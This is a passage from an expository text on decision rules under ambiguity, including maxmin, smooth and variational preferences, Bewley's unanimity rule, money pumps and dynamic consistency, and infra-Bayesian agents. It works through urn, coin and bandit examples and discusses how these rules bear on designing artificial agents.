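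Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, tested the weighted rule on 154 people who divided money among three assets at many prices. One asset paid off with a known probability of 1/3. The other two shared the remaining 2/3 in an unknown proportion, as black and yellow do in the urn. The best-fitting *w* was typically just above one half. At exactly one half, the best and worst cases cancel out and the rule agrees with expected utility. The weighted rule explained 42.9 percent of the participants better, and a single distribution with equal chances explained 44.8 percent better. So mild aversion seems typical, and full maxmin describes most people poorly. The single-distribution model allows other departures from expected utility, so the 44.8 percent are not all expected-utility maximisers.

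Peter Klibanoff, Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed the *smooth model* in 2005. It gives the agent a probability μ(P) for each distribution, along with an increasing function φ:

V(*f*) = the sum over all P of μ(P) × φ(EU_P(*f*))

Here μ represents the agent's information and φ her attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, she averages the distributions and maximises expected utility. If φ bends downward, as a square root does, she dislikes options whose expected utility varies from one distribution to another. Suppose she thinks the 60 unknown balls are equally likely to be all black or all yellow. With a square root for φ, a bet on black is as good to her as a sure 16.7 and a bet on "red or yellow" is as good as a sure 62.2, so she makes both of the usual choices. One family of φ functions has a parameter for ambiguity aversion. When the parameter is zero, the model reduces to expected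 utility, and as it grows without limit, the model approaches maxmin expected utility.

The smooth model is convenient because it separates belief from attitude and avoids the abrupt changes that come with taking a minimum. But it needs a probability for every distribution, and an agent under Knightian uncertainty may be no better able to justify those than the probabilities she lacked in the first place. An expected-utility theorist can also ask why someone who has μ doesn't use it to average over the distributions. Halevy's experiment makes that question harder to answer, because the people who were sensitive to ambiguity were mostly those who could not do the averaging.

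The macroeconomists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent start instead from one trusted model, Q, and allow for its being wrong:

V(*f*) = the minimum over all P of [EU_P(*f*) + θ × KL(P, Q)]

The last term is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far P departs from Q. The parameter θ sets the penalty for departing from Q. When θ is high, only distributions close to Q matter, and the agent behaves almost like an expected-utility maximiser who believes Q. When θ is low, she worries about models very different from Q.

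This rule is closer to expected utility than it looks. Solving the minimisation gives

V(*f*) = −θ × log of the average of exp(−utility/θ) under Q

If each state leads to a definite outcome, the agent therefore ranks options as an expected-utility maximiser would with the distribution Q and a more risk-averse utility function. If Q gives the three colours equal chances, the agent is indifferent between red and black, and the Ellsberg pattern disappears. The rule differs from expected utility only when some outcomes are themselves lotteries with known odds. Gilboa and Marinacci note that the conditions that single out this rule are closely related to some of Savage's axioms. A designer who penalises departures from a trusted model in this way may gain nothing over using a more cautious utility function.

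*Variational preferences*, which Fabio Maccheroni, Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini introduced in 2006, allow other penalties:

V(*f*) = the minimum over all P of [EU_P(*f*) + *c*(P)]

The penalty *c*(P) is low for distributions the agent takes seriously and high for those she doesn't. If the penalty is zero inside a set and infinite outside it, the rule is maxmin expected utility. For the urn, suppose the penalty is 300 × (*b* − 1/3)² when red has a probability of 1/3, and infinite otherwise. Black is then worth 25 and "red or yellow" 58.3, which produces the usual pattern again.

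Under this penalty, caution also depends on the stakes. Black is worth 25 percent less than red when the prize is 100, but only 2.5 percent less (3.25 against 3.33) when the prize is 10. Certainty independence rules this out because it requires the order of bets to stay the same when each is mixed with a sure zero, which shrinks the stakes. A maxmin agent therefore applies the same percentage discount at every scale. Variational preferences need only a weaker version of that axiom. Caution that grows with the stakes seems a better design for an agent that makes many trivial decisions and a few dangerous ones.

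### Bewley's unanimity rule

All these rules rank every pair of options. In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley dropped that requirement. Under his rule, an agent prefers *f* to *g* only if *f* has the higher expected utility under every distribution in C. If *f* has the higher expected utility under some distributions and *g* under others, she has no preference and keeps to the status quo.

The manufacturer from the previous section illustrates this. For simplicity, suppose that strong and moderate demand are equally likely if demand doesn't collapse, and let *p* be the probability of a collapse. The new plan then has an expected utility of 90 − 140*p*, the known plan 55 − 45*p*, and waiting 20. Suppose the firm puts *p* between 20 and 45 percent. Both plans are better than waiting throughout that range, so a firm that is waiting should adopt one of them. But the new plan is better than the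 known one at 20 percent and worse at 45 percent, so the firm won't switch from either plan to the other. Two firms with the same beliefs and goals may therefore follow different plans forever because they started with different ones.

Gilboa and Marinacci think the rule may describe organisations quite well, but say that many people consider it less than rational. Relying on the status quo can be an advantage for an artificial agent, because its designers can choose the status quo. If the server program's default is to leave old logs alone, it deletes them only when every distribution in its set favours deletion. The default could also be to ask a human, which is one use of incomplete preferences in the off-switch game.

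An agent can combine unanimity with maxmin expected utility. Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler later gave axioms under which both rules use the same set of priors. The agent uses unanimity for the rankings it can fully defend, and maxmin when it has to choose anyway. With *p* between 20 and 45 percent, the manufacturer would take the known plan, because it is worth at least 34.75, while the new one is worth at least 27.

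### Choosing the set of priors

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem derives the set of priors from an agent's preferences, so the designer of an agent that has no preferences yet has to choose the set instead.

The maxmin rule gives an agent a guarantee only if the true distribution is in C. In that case, the option the agent picks has a true expected utility at least as high as the value it calculated, and no other option has a higher guarantee.

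In the manufacturer's simplified problem, only the highest admissible *p* affects the choice. The firm takes the new plan if that figure is below about 37 percent, takes the known plan if it is between 37 and 78 percent, and waits if it is higher. If the firm admits nothing above 20 percent, it chooses the new plan and expects a utility of at least 62. But if the true chance of a collapse is 60 percent, the new plan's expected utility is 6, and the known plan's would have been 28. If the firm instead admits values up to 80 percent to be safe, it waits and gets 20, even if the true chance is only 10 percent and the new plan's expected utility would have been 76. A firm that rules out no value of *p* always waits. Under Bewley's rule, a firm with such a wide set always keeps to its current course, whatever that is.

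Sometimes the known facts determine the set of distributions, as with the 60 unknown balls. Partial information can too. In one of Gilboa and Marinacci's examples, an agent knows only that one state is at least twice as likely as another, so she admits every distribution that satisfies this. Most real problems have no such constraint. A designer can then admit every distribution within some distance of a best estimate, but evidence rarely determines what that distance should be. The designer can avoid choosing a distance by collecting expert models, such as the twenty climate distributions in Heal and Millner's survey. But experts who share data and methods may all be wrong in the same direction, so even a wide range of their opinions can miss the truth.

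Narrowing the set requires judging likelihood, as Gardiner's limit to realistic threats did. An expected-utility theorist will say that if the firm can judge which distributions are plausible, it should weight and average them. Defenders of sets can reply that it takes less evidence to call a distribution far-fetched than to give every distribution a weight. That seems right, but a sharp boundary excludes some distributions that are barely different from one that may decide the choice. A variational penalty makes the cutoff gradual, but the designer must then specify a whole function instead of a boundary.

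## Inconsistent plans, refused information and sure losses

Raiffa's coin toss is one case of a wider problem. An agent that uses maxmin expected utility may want a bet before it learns something and refuse the same bet afterwards, whatever it learned. A reader of a 2014 post by Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, suggested a simple example, which also works with rounder numbers.

### Two coins

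Suppose an agent is offered a ticket that costs 45 cents and pays $1 if two coins match when they are tossed. One coin is fair and the other is bent. The agent knows only that the bent coin's chance of heads, *p*, is between 0.4 and 0.6. The sums are small, so we can treat cents as units of utility.

Whatever *p* is, the chance of a match is 0.5 × *p* + 0.5 × (1 − *p*) = 0.5. The ticket is worth 50 cents under every distribution in the agent's set, so the agent buys it. Now suppose the agent sees the fair coin land before deciding whether to buy. The ticket then wins with probability *p* after heads and 1 − *p* after tails.

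| | Chance of winning | Lowest expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Before either toss | 0.5 | +5 cents |
| Fair coin shows heads | 0.4 to 0.6 | −5 cents |
| Fair coin shows tails | 0.4 to 0.6 | −5 cents |

The agent now refuses the ticket, and it can work this out in advance. It will end up with nothing if it looks at the fair coin, but will hold a bet with an expected gain of 5 cents if it doesn't. So it would pay up to 5 cents to avoid seeing a result that it could see for free. An expected-utility maximiser never has a reason to do this, because it can always look and then act as it would have anyway.

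The cause is *dilation*, in which new evidence widens the range of probabilities. Here the range goes from exactly 0.5 to 0.4–0.6 whichever way the fair coin lands. A single distribution can't behave like this, because its probability beforehand is an average of its probabilities after each possible result. If one result lowers the chance of winning, another must raise it. The same is true of each distribution in the agent's set. When *p* is 0.4, heads lowers the chance to 0.4 and tails raises it to 0.6. But the agent looks for the worst case separately after each result, so it uses *p* = 0.4 after heads and *p* = 0.6 after tails, even though no single value of *p* lowers the chance after both.

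Once the fair coin has landed, the ticket is a bet on one side of the bent coin, and the agent knows less about that than about a match. The wider range is therefore not itself a mistake, but the agent runs into trouble because it acts on the worst end of the range each time.

### Money pumps and sure losses

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, whose work Gilboa and Marinacci describe, argued that people whose betting odds break the rules of probability are open to a "Dutch book", a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. The usual argument assumes that a person has one price at which she will either buy or sell each bet. A maxmin agent has different buying and selling prices. It will pay at most 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the bent coin lands heads, and it wants at least 60 cents to issue such a ticket. Because of this gap, no set of bets it accepts at one time can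 give it a sure loss.

The agent can still miss a sure gain. Soares's post describes one bet that costs 50 cents and pays $1.10 if a bent coin like this one lands heads, and another that pays the same on tails. Together the bets yield 10 cents for certain, and the agent accepts them if they are offered at once. But it refuses each bet on its own, because the worst case is an expected loss of 6 cents.

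A sure loss becomes possible when news arrives between trades:

1. Before either toss, a dealer offers the matching ticket for 49 cents. The agent buys, because the ticket is worth 50 cents under every distribution.
2. The dealer tosses the fair coin and shows the agent the result.
3. The ticket is now worth between 40 and 60 cents. The dealer offers to buy it back for 41 cents, and the agent sells, because 41 is more than 40.

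The agent has lost 8 cents no matter how the coins land. The dealer doesn't need to know anything about the bent coin and can start again with a new pair. This is a *money pump*, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave the agent where it began with less money.

The argument assumes that the agent updates each distribution separately by Bayes' rule, judges each trade only by what may still happen, and fails to foresee at step 1 that it will sell at step 3. If any of these assumptions is false, the pump can fail. The pump also requires a dealer, although an agent can harm itself in much the same way without one.

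Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, used such cases to argue that ambiguity aversion is irrational, and their 2008 draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, works through them in detail. In one case, which uses the three-colour urn, a player can take a bet on "red or yellow" for free or pay 1 unit for a more flexible bet. The flexible bet pays 100 if the ball is yellow, and otherwise lets her choose between red and black once she learns that it is not yellow. She pays, planning to choose black, because "black or yellow" is worth at least 65.7 even after the fee. Then she learns that the ball is not yellow. The chance of red, which was exactly 1/3, could now be anything from 1/3 to 1, while the chance of black could be as low as 0. She switches to red, and so has paid 1 unit for the bet she could have had for free.

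### Three properties that conflict

The problem is not limited to the maxmin rule. Suppose a player with the usual Ellsberg preferences plans what she will bet on if she learns the ball is not yellow. If yellow pays nothing, her best plan is red. If yellow pays 100, her best plan is black. But once she knows the ball is not yellow, the payoff on yellow can't affect what she wins, so she faces the same choice in both cases. If she considers only what may still happen, she must choose the same colour both times, and so abandon one of her plans.

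This argument applies to any rule that permits the Ellsberg pattern, including the smooth model. In *Two out of three ain't bad*, a reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, Siniscalchi argues that an agent can do only two of three things: keep its plans consistent, consider only what may still happen, and be free to take any attitude to ambiguity. Hill (2020) disagrees, arguing that economists have formalised consistency wrongly and that a better version removes the conflict. But however one defines consistency, the agent still has to buy or refuse the ticket after it sees the fair coin.

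Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that the Ellsberg choices are an error. They call a choice rational if people would stand by it after someone explained its implications, and they doubt that many would stand by paying to avoid information. They think the choices come from a habit that is sensible when somebody may have rigged the odds, but that people misapply in the laboratory. The experiments on suspicion give that explanation only mixed support, but the objection to ambiguity aversion as an ideal doesn't depend on it. Anyone who defends the ideal has to give up one of the three properties and accept the consequences.

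### Restricting the set of priors

In 2003 the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed allowing only sets of priors that never cause reversals. Their condition, *rectangularity*, requires the set to contain every distribution that can be made by combining its members as follows. One member supplies the probability of each possible piece of news. For each piece of news, any member, perhaps a different one each time, supplies the probabilities of what follows. An agent with such a set can update each distribution by Bayes' rule and will still want to carry out its original plan.

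In the two-coin example, the condition forces the agent to admit a distribution in which the bent coin lands heads with probability 0.4 after the fair coin shows heads and 0.6 after it shows tails. Under that distribution the chance of a match is 0.4, so the ticket has a worst case of −5 cents from the start. The agent now consistently refuses the ticket, both before and after the toss, and the agent no longer pays to avoid looking. But it has given up a bet that was favourable under every distribution it originally took seriously, because it must now allow for a correlation between two unrelated coins.

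For the urn, Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that the natural set of priors is rectangular if the player will learn whether the ball is red, but not if she will learn whether it is yellow. To make the set rectangular in the second case, she must enlarge it to include probabilities of red as low as 1/9, although she knows that 30 of the 90 balls are red. The enlarged set also contains a distribution in which red is certain. "Black or yellow" is then worth 0 at worst, so she no longer prefers it to "red or yellow", and the Ellsberg pattern disappears.

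The set therefore depends on what the agent expects to learn and in what order, which a designer may not know. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2023) shows a further restriction on agents whose valuation of a plan today depends on how they will value it tomorrow. Under a standard monotonicity assumption, such agents must have constant absolute ambiguity aversion, meaning that raising every payoff by the same amount doesn't change how averse they are. This rules out agents that become less averse to ambiguity as they become better off.

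Despite these drawbacks, Siniscalchi reports that economists use this approach more than any other in applications. It lets them solve a long problem backwards, one step at a time. It also seems reasonable when each step brings a new unknown, such as a different bent coin every day, because then the worst case on one day has no connection to the worst case on the next.

### Foreseeing one's later choices

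An agent can instead accept that its preferences will change and plan around the changes. It works out what it will do after each piece of news and picks the best plan it will actually follow. Siniscalchi defends this approach, but he agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that an agent without such foresight is irrational, because it can end up with less in every state.

An agent with foresight avoids the money pump because it knows that it would sell the ticket for 41 cents, so it won't pay 49 cents for it. In the urn problem, foresight leads the player to take the free bet. But it doesn't stop the agent from paying to avoid seeing the fair coin.

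Siniscalchi denies that this is an aversion to information. An agent that doesn't look can carry out its plan, and it may value that enough to accept having less information. If it could bind itself to a plan, it would never turn down free information, since it could bind itself to ignore what it learned. In one of his examples, a player can bet on black alone or on "red or yellow", or she can first learn whether the ball is yellow. If she could bind herself, she could use the news to bet on yellow when the ball is yellow and on black when it isn't, which is worth 66.7 at worst. Because she can't, she will choose red when the ball isn't yellow, and she gets only the 33.3 that she could have had without the news. In another example, being unable to commit removes only part of the benefit of the information.

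This explains why the agent refuses information, but it doesn't justify the change of preference that makes commitment valuable. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare the agent with a smoker who flushes away his cigarettes. Unlike the smoker, who can't reason his craving away, an agent can change how it models uncertainty. Siniscalchi replies that if a preference survives careful reflection, theorists have no neutral basis for calling it illegitimate.

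His reply is stronger for people than for machines. A theorist may have to take a person's preferences as given, but designers choose an artificial agent's decision rule, and it is hard to see why they should build an agent that needs protection from its own later choices. If the agent could rewrite its rule before the fair coin landed, it would make itself buy the ticket after either result.

### Keeping to the plan

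An agent that carries out its original plan buys the matching ticket whichever way the fair coin lands. It doesn't fall for the money pump or pay to avoid information, whatever its attitude to ambiguity. However, its choices depend on things that can no longer happen.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein illustrate this with a sunk cost. Suppose a player will bet on red or black, for a prize of 100, if she learns that the ball is not yellow. Beforehand, she can buy a bet that pays 100 if it is yellow. If the price is 30, she buys it and plans to choose black, which guarantees an expected utility of 36.7. If the price is 40, she declines and plans to choose red, which guarantees 33.3. When she learns that the ball is not yellow, she chooses black if she has paid and red if she has not, although her evidence and the remaining bets are the same in both cases.

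Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed an updating rule that produces this behaviour. The agent drops distributions from its set until the original plan looks best again. After paying 30, the player would have to drop every urn with fewer than 15 black balls, though she would drop none if she had not paid. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that nothing she has learned counts against those urns. Siniscalchi finds no logical inconsistency in the rule, but he too is uneasy that the same news can leave an agent perceiving different amounts of ambiguity in different problems.

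The objection seems to be mainly to the adjusted beliefs, which an agent doesn't need. It can keep its original set of beliefs and follow the plan because the plan as a whole had the best guarantee. Black was good for the player because it made up for what she would lose on yellow in some urns, and it can only do that if she sticks to it. Infra-Bayesian agents build this into their updating by keeping track of what a policy would have earned had the evidence been different.

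Keeping to a plan is also difficult in practice. An expected-utility maximiser can wait to see what happens before working out what to do, but an agent that keeps to its plan has to consider every branch in advance, and the number of branches can grow exponentially. The agent also has no plan for events it didn't consider.

### Robustness instead of aversion

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that economists have not shown that ambiguity aversion is a rational response to ignorance. But he thinks ignorance does justify departing from expected utility. He starts from Bewley's unanimity rule, under which the agent leaves two options unranked when the probability distributions it considers disagree about which is better.

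The unanimity rule stops the money pump. Once the fair coin has landed, the ticket is worth between 40 and 60 cents, so selling it for 41 is not better under every distribution, and the agent keeps it. In general, news can remove the agent's reason for preferring its plan, but it never makes switching better under every distribution. But an agent that looks at the coin before buying may still miss the 5-cent gain, because its status quo is then to have no ticket, and buying one for 45 cents is no longer better under every distribution.

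Nehring argues that an agent should choose among unranked options by looking for *robustness*, which roughly means taking every reasonable distribution into account and favouring none arbitrarily. His main example is a version of Pascal's wager with many rival gods. A secular life is worth −10 if any of the gods exists and 0 if none does. Following a faith is worth 9 if its own god exists, −11 if another does, and −1 if none does. With *m* faiths and no reason to favour one, a believer might as well pick at random. If one of the gods exists, a random faith has an expected utility of −11 + 20/*m*, which is below −10 when there are more than 20 faiths. A random faith is then worse than a secular life whether or not one of the gods exists, and Nehring concludes that the robust choice is a secular life.

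If a government bans every faith but one, this argument no longer works, because no arbitrary choice remains. Whether to prefer a secular life to a particular faith can therefore depend on which other faiths are available. The standard objection to minimax regret was that it depends on the menu, but Nehring thinks that such dependence is legitimate here. Adding a third option shouldn't change which of two options is better, but robustness matters only when judgements of that kind don't settle the choice, and it concerns how well the agent can justify choosing an option from this menu.

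That is a fair defence of the principle, but it is less reassuring as a way to design an agent. Under Nehring's own tentative rule, an agent picks between any two unranked options with equal probability, so one that had seen the fair coin would buy the ticket half the time. Testers would also learn less from watching an agent choose from one menu, because it might choose differently from another menu.

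### Soares's case against the maxmin rule

Soares rejects maxmin expected utility as an ideal even when no one is trying to extract money from the agent. In one of his posts on Knightian uncertainty, he describes two expected-utility maximisers that would make the same choices as a maxmin agent. One believes that nature sets the odds against it after it bets, even if the coin has already landed. The other cares only about the possible world where its odds are worst. Soares finds both absurd and takes this as evidence against maxmin.

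A later post, *Knightian uncertainty*, argues that the rule doesn't even make an agent cautious. In its example, an agent faces one of two boxes and doesn't know which. Drawer B pays $2 in one box and $10 in the other. In the worse box, drawer A loses $1,000 99 percent of the time, but its rare prize is large enough to give it a higher expected value than drawer B. A maxmin agent that values only money opens drawer A, because it is pessimistic about which box it faces but not about the known odds inside the box.

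Soares is right that a set of priors protects an agent only against errors in its probabilities. Designers who want the agent to avoid a known 99 percent chance of losing $1,000 have to give that loss a low enough utility, as they would for an expected-utility maximiser. But utilities can't reproduce the mountaineer's refusal both to climb and to bet on a storm. Soares thinks utilities can supply all the caution an agent needs, and so would have to say that one of her refusals was a mistake.

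His most striking example is a tennis match that has already finished. The agent thinks its probability for one player's victory should be either 0 or 1, but has no idea which. Someone offers it odds of a billion to one on whichever player it likes, and a maxmin agent refuses, because the player it picks may have lost. As before, the agent can toss a fair coin to pick a player. This gives it an even chance of winning the bet, whoever won the match, so it should accept. But once the coin has picked a player, the agent will want to refuse again, so this defence works only if it keeps to its plan.

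Soares also complains that a maxmin agent must play defensively forever, however favorable its environment turns out to be. Whether it must depends on its set of distributions. If each distribution puts all its probability on a single value of *p*, no number of tosses will change any of them, and the range stays at 0.4 to 0.6. If each distribution instead spreads its probability over all the values of *p* in that range, their predictions will converge as the agent sees more tosses. A designer therefore has to check that the set allows the agent to learn.

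The best argument for the maxmin rule is that it guarantees a minimum expected payoff. Suppose an agent is offered only a 45-cent ticket that pays $1 if the bent coin lands heads. An agent that settles on *p* = 0.5 for lack of evidence will buy, and if *p* is really 0.4, it loses an average of 5 cents a ticket. A maxmin agent refuses and loses nothing. The guarantee holds only if the true distribution is in the agent's set and, over a series of choices, only if the agent also keeps to its plan. Soares would answer that the agent also misses an average gain of 15 cents a ticket if *p* is 0.6, and that it should weigh the possible gain against the possible loss. He does accept the rule as a rough guide for people, who tend to be overconfident.

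An agent that keeps to its plan is closer to Soares's ideal than it first appears. If its set of distributions is closed and convex and it may randomise, the plan with the best guarantee also maximises expected utility under some distribution in the set. That distribution can have *p* = 0.5 for the matching ticket, but needs *p* to be 0.45 or less for the ticket on heads. The remaining disagreement is about whether the distribution an agent acts on may depend on the bets it is offered. Soares would say that a belief about a coin should not depend on those bets.

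## Infra-Bayesian agents

An agent that keeps to its plan as it learns has to remember what the plan was worth in the cases that new information has ruled out. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning agents whose beliefs store this information. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy developed it with Alexander Appel, and they introduced it in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa. They wanted an agent that could learn in a world too complicated for it to model, rather than an explanation of how people bet on urns.

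### Partial hypotheses

Most guarantees for Bayesian agents assume realizability, which means that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. This assumption can't hold for an agent in the real world. The world contains the agent itself and may contain more complex agents, so describing it exactly would take more computation than the agent has.

The problem is worse when the environment contains other learners. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may not itself belong to the class, in which case at least one player faces an opponent who is not among their hypotheses.

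Learning theorists usually respond to unquantifiable uncertainty by assuming nothing about the environment and guaranteeing only that the agent will do about as well as the best strategy in a given list. When the agent's actions affect what happens next, meeting such a guarantee is usually impossible with a reasonable amount of data.

Kosoy and Appel instead let a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Suppose an agent observes a long string of bits in which every second bit is 0 and the rest follow no pattern it could work out. It can still learn the rule about the zeros, and the corresponding hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that obey this rule, without weights assigned to them. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe its own movements and the objects it handles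 fairly well, but the people around it may react to what it did last week in ways that only a set of distributions can describe.

Given an infra-Bayesian hypothesis, the agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility (maxmin expected utility). Researchers call the imaginary opponent who picks the worst environment Murphy.

### Affine measures and infradistributions

An agent can choose a plan using only a set of distributions, but it needs more than that to update, as the matching coins example showed. Kosoy and Appel therefore attach two extra numbers to each distribution. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version for problems with finitely many outcomes.

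An *affine measure* consists of a probability distribution μ over histories, a scale λ and an offset *b*, where neither number is negative. A history is a complete sequence of actions and observations. If *f* gives the payoff of each history, the affine measure assigns it the value

a(*f*) = λ × (expected value of *f* under μ) + *b*

At the start, λ is 1 and *b* is 0, so this is ordinary expected utility. As evidence arrives, the scale λ shrinks to the probability that μ assigned to that evidence, and the offset *b* accumulates the value of the outcomes that the evidence ruled out.

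An *infradistribution* is a set of affine measures. (The full theory adds some technical conditions.) Its *lower expectation* is the lowest value that any member assigns:

E(*f*) = the minimum of a(*f*) over all a in the set

If every member has a scale of 1 and an offset of 0, this is maxmin expected utility. If the set has only one member, it is expected utility, so an infra-Bayesian agent can also be an ordinary Bayesian one.

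An agent can combine hypotheses in two ways. Suppose a ticket pays 100 if a coin lands heads, and the probability of heads is 0.4 under one hypothesis and 0.6 under another. In a *weighted mixture*, the agent gives each hypothesis a probability and averages the expected payoffs, so with equal weights the ticket is worth 50. In an *unweighted mixture*, it puts both hypotheses in one set and uses the lowest expected payoff, so the ticket is worth 40. An agent can also nest one mixture inside the other. If it gives a probability of 0.1 to the coin having two heads and 0.9 to the unweighted pair, the ticket is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 40 = 46.

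The designer must choose a weighted or unweighted mixture for each unknown, and this choice affects what the agent can learn. In a weighted mixture, evidence shifts the weights much as it does under Bayes' rule. An unweighted mixture has no weights to shift, but a member that gave the evidence a low probability ends up with a small scale, so later payoffs have less effect on that member's value.

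### The update

When the agent makes an observation, it updates in three steps:

1. For each affine measure, it discards the histories that the observation rules out. It doesn't raise the probabilities of the remaining histories to make up for this.
2. It works out what its plan would have earned in the discarded histories, multiplies this by their probability, and adds the result to the offset.
3. It shifts and rescales the whole set so that a payoff of 0 in every history is worth 0 and a payoff of 1 in every history is worth 1.

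In symbols, let L be 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the others, and let *g* be the payoff under the agent's plan. The first two steps are then

(λμ, *b*) → (λμL, *b* + λμ((1 − L)*g*))

where the last term is the expected value of *g* over the discarded histories, multiplied by λ. The third step treats every option alike, so it doesn't change which one is best. For a set with a single member, the whole procedure gives the same choices as Bayes' rule.

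In the matching-coins example, an agent that updated each distribution separately wanted the 45-cent ticket, which paid $1 on a match, before the fair coin landed but refused it afterwards. Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent plans to buy whichever way the fair coin lands, and it lands heads. Every scale is now 0.5, and each offset is half the expected gain from buying after tails. Leaving out the third step, the values in cents are:

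| Bent coin's chance of heads | Offset from the tails branch | Added by buying now | Total if it buys | Total if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7.5 | −2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | −2.5 | 7.5 | 5 | −2.5 |

Including the agent's initial 45 cents would make every offset positive without changing the comparison. Buying is worth 5 cents under every probability, while refusing is worth −2.5 cents at worst, so the agent sticks to its plan. The money pump fails for the same reason. If the agent had paid 49 cents for the ticket and planned to keep it, selling it back for 41 cents after heads would be worth −8.5 cents at worst, while keeping it would be worth 1 cent.

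The offset can also break a tie. Diffractor and Vanessa motivate it with an example in which a fair coin lands and the agent then says "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment, the agent earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other, if the coin lands tails, the agent earns 0.5 whatever it says. If it lands heads, the agent earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

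If the coin lands heads, either answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so an agent that ignored the tails branch would be indifferent between them. But if the agent would have said "tails" after tails, that branch contributes 0.5 in the first environment and only 0.25 in the second. Saying "heads" brings the totals to 1 and 0.25, and saying "tails" brings them to 0.5 and 0.75. The agent should say "tails", because this raises its worst-case total from 0.25 to 0.5.

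Since the offset depends on the plan, the update can preserve a bad plan as well as a good one. Suppose the agent with the matching coins had planned to refuse the ticket after tails. Its offsets after heads would all be 0, and buying would be worth −2.5 cents at worst, so it would refuse after heads too. An agent that checks one branch at a time can therefore find no fault with either "always buy" or "always refuse", even though always buying guarantees 5 cents and always refusing guarantees nothing. The agent has to compare whole plans to find the better one.

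The beliefs of an infra-Bayesian agent also depend on its goals. Bayesians with the same prior and evidence reach the same posterior whatever their goals, but infra-Bayesian agents may not, because each agent's update includes the utility its own plan would have gained in outcomes the evidence has ruled out. Al-Najjar and Weinstein objected to choices that depend on things that can no longer happen, and this update makes that dependence part of the agent's beliefs. The benefit is that the agent never wants to abandon a plan that was best at the start.

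### The first experiments

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues published the first working infra-Bayesian agent that learns from rewards. It handles only small problems, mostly *bandits*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options and receives a random reward each time. The program describes each infradistribution by its corner points, as a polygon can be described by its corners. Updating never creates new corners, so the list stays short. As a check, the researchers ran the agent with a single affine measure on four ordinary bandits, and it made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent.

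In the researchers' interval bandit, the first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change every round, perhaps to the agent's disadvantage. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. At worst, the first arm's true probability is 0.7 and the second's is 0.4, for a regret of 0.3 a round. The researchers compared this agent with Bayesian agents that were each certain that both probabilities were at particular ends of their ranges. A Bayesian agent that always picks the first arm can have a regret of 0.5 a round.

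This is a weak test, because few Bayesians would be certain of one corner of the allowed range. As Aryal and colleagues point out, a Bayesian with a uniform prior over that range would also pick the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent also learns nothing in this test, so it would still pick the second arm even if the first had given higher rewards for a thousand rounds. That is reasonable if an opponent may be making the first arm look good to lure the agent, but it loses reward if the first arm is simply better.

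Their *trap bandit* does allow learning. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, that is all. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm pays more, but puts the safe and risky worlds in an unweighted mixture. The Bayesian agents give the risky world a prior probability. These are the results for agents that always pick the arm that looks best:

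| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 0.04 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.65 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, and exactly as well as a Bayesian with the right one. The misinformed Bayesian barely improved when it was made to explore more by acting on hypotheses drawn at random from its posterior, and its catastrophe rate was still 0.645.

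When most worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 equals 99 such pulls. The agent evidently identified the arm with the higher reward and then avoided it, because that arm would be the dangerous one in a risky world.

The comparison also doesn't show that an agent needs a worst-case rule to avoid the trap. The regret figures are consistent with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. That risk lowers the arm's expected reward by 10, while its advantage over the other arm is only 0.4. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm had the higher reward, and considered only the next pull, would therefore avoid the trapped arm if its prior for the risky world was above 4 percent. The Bayesian agent that failed had a prior of 1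 percent for the risky world, when the true probability was 99 percent. With a loss this large, even a vague suspicion of the risk makes an expected-utility maximiser careful. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage is that it stays careful even when its designer has no such suspicion, provided that the designer included the risky world among the possibilities.

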